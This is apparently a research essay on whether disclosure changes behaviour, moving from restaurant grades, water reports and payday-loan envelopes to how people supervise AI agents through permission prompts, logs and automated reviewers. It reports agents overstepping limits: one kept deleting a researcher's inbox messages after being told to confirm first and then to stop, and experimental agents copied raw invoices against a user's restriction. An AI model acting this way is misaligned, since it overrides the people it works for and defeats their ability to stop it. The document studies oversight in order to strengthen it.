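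As the outbreak ended, illness fell across the region. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, they found almost the same apparent effect of grading there, although no county had changed its grading policy.

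Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles still fell markedly compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. But Orange County's salmonella rate had already fallen by 18% in 1996, so the end of the outbreak is a more likely explanation. The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect because hospital data are so erratic.

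The dispute also weakens the result for inspection scores, although Ho and colleagues did not re-examine those scores. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a low score could drive away a restaurant's customers, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that kitchens were cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. The revenue figures are firmer evidence, and they suggest that customers noticed the letter and some acted on it.

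### Water reports that few customers could act on

A 1996 US law requires every community water supplier to report its violations of quality standards to customers once a year, even though households can't easily change suppliers. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more must mail the report, while the smallest need only provide it on request.

*Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* describes Bennear and Olmstead's study of Massachusetts water suppliers, which compared those that had to mail their reports with smaller ones that did not. The original paper, *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, covers 517 water systems from 1990 to 2003. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

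*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) extended the analysis to more than 46,000 systems nationwide. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted at least four years. Having to produce a report seemed to matter much more than whether the supplier mailed it, printed it in a newspaper or put it online.

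Customers' purchases probably had little to do with this. People drink only a tiny share of the water they use, so a supplier loses almost nothing when they switch to bottled water. Bennear and Olmstead originally thought that suppliers were responding to political pressure or the fear of it. But the national effect did not vary with customers' demographics or politics. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that suppliers learned from compiling the reports and improved their processes.

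Bennear and Olmstead had earlier dismissed that explanation, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Perhaps managers look harder at figures they are about to publish. Baker and colleagues could not test this idea because they had no data on suppliers' internal processes.

The violation records are also unreliable. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations to the national database, and earlier research found that some suppliers chose their samples to avoid detecting violations. If the reports encouraged more selective sampling, recorded violations would fall without the water getting cleaner. Because every supplier had to start reporting at about the same time, the national estimate also depends heavily on comparing the years before and after, when other things may have changed too.

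The economist Michelle Marcus found that people buy bottled water in response to a water safety violation, but only when they are notified immediately, according to Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise*.

### Factories that published their toxic emissions

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register in which American manufacturers must report their emissions of listed chemicals. National releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reports that this apparent success led many people to call information rules the third wave of environmental law. But the rule applied to the whole country at once, alongside other pollution laws, so the total doesn't show how much of the fall was due to disclosure.

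Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that companies whose share prices fell most on the day their emissions figures were published went on to cut emissions more than others in their industry. Pressure from investors may therefore explain some of the cuts. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, casts doubt on this. After correcting a flaw in the usual method, it found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices around reporting dates. It concludes that state and local governments probably used the figures to put pressure on polluters, and that people have credited the register with some of the effects of conventional regulation.

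The results also depended on what those governments did with the figures. According to *Information Disclosure Policy*, state programmes that only distributed the data reduced the total weight of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks, while programmes that processed the data reduced the risks significantly. A factory can lower its total by cutting large releases of a fairly mild chemical while still releasing a small amount of a very poisonous one, and a resident who reads only the total would not notice.

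Companies also read each other's figures. Tomar (2023) studied a later rule that requires thousands of American industrial facilities to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. Facilities reduced emissions by 7.9% after the data became public, apparently because managers could compare their plants with others and were worried about future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect, which is some evidence against the idea that water suppliers improved simply because they compiled their data.

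Some of the reduction may only have shifted emissions to other plants. Power plants below a certain size did not have to report, and Niskanen Center's *Public Disclosure Affects Emission Rates at Fossil Fuel Fired Power Plants* finds that companies owning both kinds of plant cut emission rates at those that reported and raised them by 25% to 60% at those that did not. A provider that had to publish its main agent's error rate might similarly move the riskiest tasks to a product the rule did not cover.

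### A better envelope for payday loans

A payday loan is a small advance that the borrower repays, with a fee, on her next payday. The fee is typically $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, which usually amounts to an annual rate of well over 400%. Many borrowers mistake the fee for an annual rate of 15%.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tried to correct such mistakes in 77 stores of a national chain. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* gives the sample as 1,441 borrowers. Clerks handed over the cash in an envelope, and the researchers randomly varied the text on it by store and day. One version compared the 443% APR of a typical payday loan with 16% for a credit card. Another showed that keeping a $300 payday loan for three months costs $270 in fees, compared with $15 in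 interest on a credit card. A third showed how many times people usually renew a loan before paying it off.

The version with dollar amounts worked best. Over the next four months, people who received it were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow from the chain in each pay cycle, a reduction of 11%. They borrowed an average of $55 less per cycle, compared with $38 less for the APR version and $28 less for the one about renewals. Some borrowers also received a planner to help them save toward repayment, but it made no difference.

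The chain did not change its loans, so this result came from the borrowers' own choices. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that people at the counter have already decided to borrow, so the envelope was meant to influence their next loan. The envelope also showed the repayment due date, which gave borrowers a reason to keep it.

The effect was still modest. Bertrand and Morse's figures imply that about 48% of people who received the dollar version borrowed again in a typical pay cycle, compared with about 54% of the control group. Many had few alternatives. They cite a survey in which credit card companies had rejected 62% of payday borrowers. The chain's records also can't show whether the people who stopped borrowing there went to a competitor.

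From January 2012, Texas required lenders to give customers a sheet combining the experiment's three messages before every payday loan. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, found that loan volume fell by 13% in the first six months, with no increase in prices. Their data covered more than one lender, so switching between stores is less likely to explain the fall here.

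Austin and Dallas went further, limiting loans to 20% of a borrower's gross monthly income and requiring borrowers to repay a quarter of the principal at each renewal. Loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, but only once the cities began enforcing the rules, at least four months after they became law.

Lenders may also have adapted to the rules over time. Texas Appleseed's *Payday and Auto Title Lending in Texas* (2023), an advocacy group's analysis of state data, found that fees on payday and car-title loans rose by 34% between 2012 and 2015, while the value of new loans fell by 9%. A main reason was the growth of instalment loans, whose volume more than doubled. Fees might have risen even faster without the disclosure, but borrowers as a group still paid more.

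### Fitting disclosure into existing routines

Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of routines that users and disclosers already follow. Users need the information when and where they normally decide, in a form they can use at once. Disclosers need to notice how users respond through something they already track, such as sales or complaints. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Fung, Graham and Weil's study of 18 transparency policies, which found that public disclosures often failed or even did harm because the information was poor or disclosers found loopholes.

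Fung, Graham and Weil use the Los Angeles restaurant grades as their model case. A diner looking at a restaurant from the street is already deciding whether to go in, and the owner already tracks revenue. Ho and colleagues object that the three based their view of restaurant grading entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. But the theory depends on diners responding to the grades, and the revenue figures still support that even if the health benefits are uncertain.

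*Digitizing Disclosure* found a similar response on Yelp, a website where many people already choose restaurants. When Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only for restaurants with the worst conditions reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received one alert were also less likely to receive another.

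The water reports fitted suppliers' routines much better than customers', because suppliers already tested their water and reported to the state, while most households had no regular decisions to make about their water.

A simple grade also depends on people wanting roughly the same thing. In a Stanford GSB article (2005), Leslie warned that one grade would work less well for American health insurance plans, because some customers want the lowest cost and others want the best care at any price. Insurers might also neglect things the grade did not measure in order to raise it. Grading shopping agents poses the same problem, since one user may want the cheapest coffee machine and another may care more about being able to return it.

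### Replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider

Bubb agrees that disclosures meant to improve careful decisions usually fail, but argues that others work by influencing people without teaching them much. After Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories, although surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories. By one estimate, graphic warnings on Canadian cigarette packets reduced smoking by 12% to 20%.

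Frightening warnings can make people's beliefs less accurate. Bubb calculated from survey data that only 41.5% of smokers underestimate the risk of dying from smoking, so a frightening picture would push the other 58.5% further from the truth. He thinks this may be acceptable for smoking, where regulators can be confident about what is good for people. Such warnings are harder to justify for an AI agent's purchases, because a warning alarming enough to stop a bad order could also stop a good one.

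Two other replies in The Regulatory Review disagree about what the failures prove. One accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The other accepts that disclosure usually fails but blames governments that use it as a "fig leaf" for not regulating. Ben-Shahar and Schneider partly agree with the second reply, writing in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) that policymakers must sometimes decide which problems need a meaningful regulatory response.

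Without the mandates, companies would still write their own fine print and could still take advantage of customers who don't read it.

The restaurant, water and payday loan cases make it hard to accept that mandated disclosure inherently fails. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that disclosure rarely helps people make complicated decisions well, because even the closest example, the payday envelopes, concerned a loan with only a few features to understand.

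### How many of the conditions hold for agents

Disclosure is most likely to change behavior if people receive a simple rating when they are choosing and have a real alternative. It also helps if someone has verified the data, and if the discloser deals with the same people often enough to lose something by disappointing them. Of the cases here, only the restaurant grades clearly met all these conditions.

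An agent's user may see a permission prompt just before a purchase, and she can usually refuse and shop for herself. But she has no standard rating to consult and mostly has to trust what the provider publishes. A company deploying an agent can ask questions and run its own tests before it buys, but switching to an alternative becomes more expensive once it has rebuilt its accounting department around one product.

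The shop that receives the $640 order would find a $500 limit even easier to use than a letter grade, but nobody has to send it the limit, and the shop often can't verify it. The shop can refuse the order, though only by giving up the sale, and it may never deal with that customer's agent again.

| Condition | User | Deployer | Counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rating | No | No | No |
| Information at the moment of choice | Sometimes, in a permission prompt | Usually, if it asks before buying | Rarely |
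| Real alternatives | Usually | Usually, until it depends on one product | Yes, at the cost of a sale |
| Verified data | Rarely | Sometimes, from its own tests | Rarely |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

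## Do people who supervise agents act on what they are told?

Like a hygiene card outside a restaurant, an agent's permission prompt informs people just before they decide. But the agent's user may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon, far more than the one card a diner reads in an evening. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may have stopped reading the requests, or nearly all the requests may be fine.

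### What an overseer sees

Before an agent starts work, its user may see a plan of its steps. While it works, she may see permission requests and a reasoning trace, a running account in plain language of what the agent is doing and why. Afterwards, she can usually read a summary, a log of actions or, for code, a diff that marks every changed line.

Permission requests give supervisors the most control, because the agent must wait for an answer, but they often contain the least information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only the question "Allow this action?"

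*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt that reads "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt lacked an explanation of what the command would do to the files (a few involved both).

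People who supervise agents don't always read long records in full. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 58% wanted a permanent log of the agent's actions, but 42% said they sometimes skimped on reading its reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

### How developers supervise agents

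Most of this research concerns software developers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents daily, so the group probably supervised agents better than most people would. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who warn against generalising from the results.

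The developers oversaw their agents in four ways. They set limits in advance, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent, monitored it while it worked, and reviewed the results afterwards. Monitoring was rare, and most developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. They talked most about reviewing finished work. One developer read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

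At each stage they lacked information they wanted. Some did not know what reasoning the agent used, or what happened to customer data it sent to another company's model. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but always sounded confident. Reviewing code they had not written was also slow. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. After each correction they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

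So the developers took shortcuts. They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, accepted code because it passed its tests, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

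Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for the first three, since a good set of tests can catch more than a tired reader. The last is more worrying, because a developer who doesn't know Go most needs a statement of what the agent does badly in Go and is least able to check the agent's work against it.

Salerno and colleagues' larger survey suggests that people treat permission requests similarly. About 48% of respondents said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But respondents said they looked harder at risky requests, such as those to delete files (77%). As with online terms, people may overstate how much they read. In a much smaller sample of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read the prompts carefully and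 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

### What people approve, and when they interrupt

Anthropic's usage data, which avoid the problem of self-reporting, show that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

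Approval also changes with experience. In the February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

People were less involved in difficult work. On the public API, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and it tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

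All of this evidence comes from one company, and most of it from one product that asked for permission by default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have instead used "auto mode", in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer permission requests.

### How many wrong actions people catch

Researchers plant wrong actions and count how many of them the supervisors stop, because approval rates don't show how many of the approved actions were wrong.

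For its August article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid software testers work with a coding agent. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no software background as they supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as emails and purchases. Seven of these actions went beyond the task the user had set.

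*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of which broke the user's restrictions. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file with an innocent name and asks to send it to the auditor.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the tests the researchers supplied.

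| Experiment | Supervisors | Wrong action | Share stopped or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Error in code that passed its tests | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers shown a conventional prompt | Action that broke the user's restrictions | 45% |
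| Yan | People who approved each action separately | Action beyond the assigned task | 60% |

The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the frequency of wrong actions may explain some of the gap. Wrong actions made up half of Hossain and colleagues' requests and more than a third of Yan's, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

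Anthropic's figure may still be too low for real users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The company also had a reason to welcome a low figure, since it was announcing that an automated reviewer would become the default. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar loss of alertness. Programmers who had just seen the agent's code fail its tests corrected 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came next. When a task with correct code came in between, programmers corrected only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

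Hossain and colleagues' result has another explanation. Their conventional prompt showed neither the user's original restriction nor the earlier steps, so a careful reader could easily have approved the invoice file. With both on the screen, people stopped 68% of wrong actions, up from 45%. Showing an agent's authority next to the action it proposes therefore looks promising, though the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16, and people refused 13% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. When the screen also included a summary of the consequences, people stopped 76% of wrong actions, but the improvement over the full log could be due to chance.

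Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful in Yan's experiment. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action separately. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious.

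### A warning that the tests were incomplete

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also included something close to a declaration of limits: the instructions told every programmer that the supplied tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. One participant nevertheless said of two sets of tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The experiment had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may have made such assumptions less common, but it did not prevent this one.

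Most programmers did act on the warning, or at least did more than it took to pass the tests. There were 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden error, and they went as follows:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made some further check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
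| Corrected it | 26 |

Programmers corrected two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28. The largest drop was between checking the agent's work at all and running a check that could reveal the error. In one billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. The warning was true but gave programmers no idea where to look. A more specific one, such as "This agent often mishandles refunds," would probably have helped them more.

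The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but skill in Python, the language of the tasks, did. Beginners corrected 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues, reports that an interface that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

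Results improved in the second round, after the programmers had seen how their first three solutions performed. More of them recognised the errors, although they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of this, but learning that they had just missed an error may also have taught them something that a general warning had not.

### How supervising weakens the supervisor

Researchers who study people and machines described this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet have to take over in the cases the machines can't handle. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only monitor a system understand less of what it is doing and intervene less effectively.

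People who supervise agents can lose situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening and understanding its significance. An accountant who entered every invoice herself would remember that a supplier had already billed for March. If she now only approves an agent's payments, she may not recognise a second March bill as a duplicate. Automation bias is a different failure, in which she has both bills in front of her but approves the payment anyway because the agent recommended it. A fuller log could help with the loss of situation awareness, but not necessarily with automation bias.

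Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make both problems worse, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user wants the agent to finish quickly but is also supposed to restrain it. She can't read fast enough to follow its plans, tools and reasoning, so she relies on shortcuts. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the knowledge she would need to judge it, and a beginner who starts with an agent may never gain that knowledge.

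Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. AI companies commonly train their models on human feedback, so if that feedback includes careless approvals, later models could learn that the approved behaviour was acceptable.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The experiments show fairly clearly that people miss wrong actions, and Dissanayake and colleagues' results for beginners suggest that losing skill would make them miss more. The evidence that using agents causes this loss of skill is much less direct. Some of it comes from other uses of AI. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is little evidence of whether they would catch a duplicate payment. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developer interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The two papers share an author (Passi), and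 the interviews took place only once, so they can't show that anyone got worse over time.

If the argument is right, a notice is a weak remedy. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, but that awareness won't help an accountant remember an invoice she never handled.

### Too many actions, or too late

One developer told Salerno and colleagues that checking permissions defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Taken literally, that is 360 requests an hour. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 39 seconds with a full log. At that rate, reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take almost four hours. At 16 seconds per request, it would still take more than an hour and a half.

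A person who supervises several agents has less time for each. Some agents also pass work to sub-agents, and another developer told Salerno and colleagues that you "can't really perceive" what those sub-agents are doing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, meaning the stretches an agent works before it stops, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

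People who supervise agents sometimes learn of an action too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that finish a consequential action faster than anyone could react, and others that never pause for approval. Attempts to intervene can also fail. Yan recounts how an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She had noticed and understood the error but had no working stop button, so better disclosure would not have saved her messages.

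Late review is still useful if someone can undo the action. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so they can reasonably wait until the agent has finished to review its work. Late review is less useful to a shopper whose agent has bought a coffee machine that can't be returned.

Anthropic's February data suggest that irreversible actions are rare, at about 0.8% of those taken through its API. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. A person could examine those eight carefully if something picked them out beforehand.

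### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In February, Anthropic argued that experienced users were still overseeing agents, but by watching and intervening when necessary instead of approving each step. But in August, it wrote that users' high approval rate suggested many were "clicking through reflexively", although most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines and isn't proof of what users want.

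The approval rate can't establish whether people who supervise agents act on what they are told, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. For example, a careful user and a careless user could each approve 970 of 1,000 requests.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests received | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong requests refused | 30 | 14 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 16 |
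| Wrong requests approved | 0 | 86 |

The numbers are invented, except for the careless user's rate of catching wrong requests, which matches that of Anthropic's testers. Nobody could tell these users apart without knowing how many requests were wrong.

Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they do refuse when they care about the decision. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that users read the prompts that follow.

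The rise in interruptions is better evidence for selective oversight, but it is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same data and said in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points. In Anthropic's analysis, about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent or filled in context in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more input anyway.

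The August article also compares sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This counts against the idea that people who approve each step do so carefully. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the flagged sessions were not typical.

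Better experiments could distinguish between the two interpretations. With users' consent, a provider could insert a few fake dangerous requests into their real projects and block any of these that users approved. If users read the requests, they should refuse most of the fake ones and few of the harmless ones. They should also take longer to decide on a request to delete files than on one to read them.

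To test whether users intervene selectively after they stop approving each step, a provider could randomly assign experienced users either to approve every action or to watch and interrupt, then count the wrong actions that took effect in each group. If Anthropic's February interpretation is right, the users who watch should let through no more wrong actions than the other group, and they should interrupt mostly before wrong actions rather than when the agent is slow.

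## What design could make a declaration change a decision?

The design of a notice affects how many wrong actions people stop, as Hossain and colleagues found when they added the user's restrictions to the screen. A designer also chooses when a notice appears, who receives it, what the reader can do about it, and what happens if nobody answers. Experiments can compare these options. Researchers in computer security and medicine have already run some, because computer users and doctors both tend to dismiss warnings they see often.

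### Warnings that people stop noticing

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation over three weeks. Each weekday, 102 students downloaded and ranked Android apps on their own phones. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. They had to pass a quiz on these permissions and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

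At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%. They had shown that they knew the rule, so it is more likely that they stopped paying attention. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than many users of agents see.

Other students saw warnings that looked different each time, drawn from 16 designs, half of them animated. They still rejected 76% of the risky apps at the end, so varying the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. The novelty may wear off after more than three weeks, though. Students in both groups were also more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without a warning about one, which is a reason not to send an agent's user a daily message that all is well.

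Routine messages can also make people pay less attention to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found in an online experiment that habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once. The effect depended on how similar the two looked. A message that an agent has exceeded its limit should therefore look nothing like the message that it has finished a task.

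Changing only the words may not be enough. In an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text of a familiar message had changed. People could easily make the same mistake with a prompt that always reads "Allow this purchase?" and varies only the amount.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

Hospital software often alerts doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact dangerously. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, much as an agent's overseer can refuse or approve an action. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed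 as very severe.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In the review, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Many alerts don't require the doctor to do anything new. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant. Doctors who read every alert will soon learn that most are a waste of time, and will then be more likely to miss an important one.

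*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. A doctor may be overloaded, with too much work and too many alerts to sort through, or desensitised from seeing the same alert too often. A new colour or animation might therefore counter desensitisation, but it would not help an overloaded accountant who has 200 payments to approve before lunch.

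### Designs that improved responses

Hospitals have had some success with sorting alerts by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the first centre and 10% at the second.

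Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the first centre and 34% at the second, but the 100% is mostly due to the block, which left them no choice. The figures for moderately severe alerts (29% and 10%) are better evidence that sorting made people pay attention, though the two centres may have differed in other ways.

*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised trial. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues randomised the order in which nine Dutch intensive care units began using software that showed only high-risk alerts. Among 9,887 patients, the software reduced use of high-risk drug combinations by 12%, with a margin of error from 5% to 18%. This result is especially useful because it measures what patients received rather than what doctors clicked. But only five of the units had used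 alerts about drug combinations before. The other four presumably went from no alerts to some, so the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of showing fewer.

An alert can also suggest what to do. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a machine-learning system that flagged only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and, for each one flagged, recommended a diagnosis that might explain it. Doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group, and some doctors responded by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier than giving up a drug they had chosen.

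All these effect sizes are rough. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most of the studies it reviewed did not meet its quality criteria. For example, only two of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join.

Designers should also find out what triggers their alerts before redesigning them. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts, one pairing of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of those alerts. If most of these were unnecessary, a more precise rule for that pair could have nearly halved the interruptions. The hospital's pharmacists also reviewed overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, but prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. A company could similarly have a second employee review the alerts that an agent's supervisor dismisses.

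### How false alarms use up attention

As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, four of them outside its authority. A filter checks every action and alerts the overseer only to suspicious ones. It catches 90% of the unauthorized actions, or 3.6 a day on average, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 396, or 19.8 a day. The overseer now sees about 23 actions a day instead of 400, and about 15% of those are unauthorized.

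The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate falls to 1%. The review times assume 39 seconds per alert, the typical time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with a full log.

| | No filter | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or alerts a day | 400 | 23.4 | 7.6 |
| Share that are real | 1% | 15% | 48% |
| Bad actions the filter misses each day | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
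| Time to review them | 4 hours 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

The filter that wrongly flags 5% of permitted actions sends more false alarms than real ones because permitted actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. For the same reason, the alerts can become less worth reading as the agent improves. If the agent exceeded its authority only once a day, this filter would still send about 21 alerts, and only 4% would be real.

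A lower false-alarm rate doesn't reduce the 0.4 bad actions a day that the filter misses, and the overseer still has to stop the ones it flags. If she stops 60% of those, as Yan's participants did when they approved each action separately, 1.8 bad actions a day will go through in total. If fewer false alarms make her careful enough to stop 80%, the total falls to 1.1.

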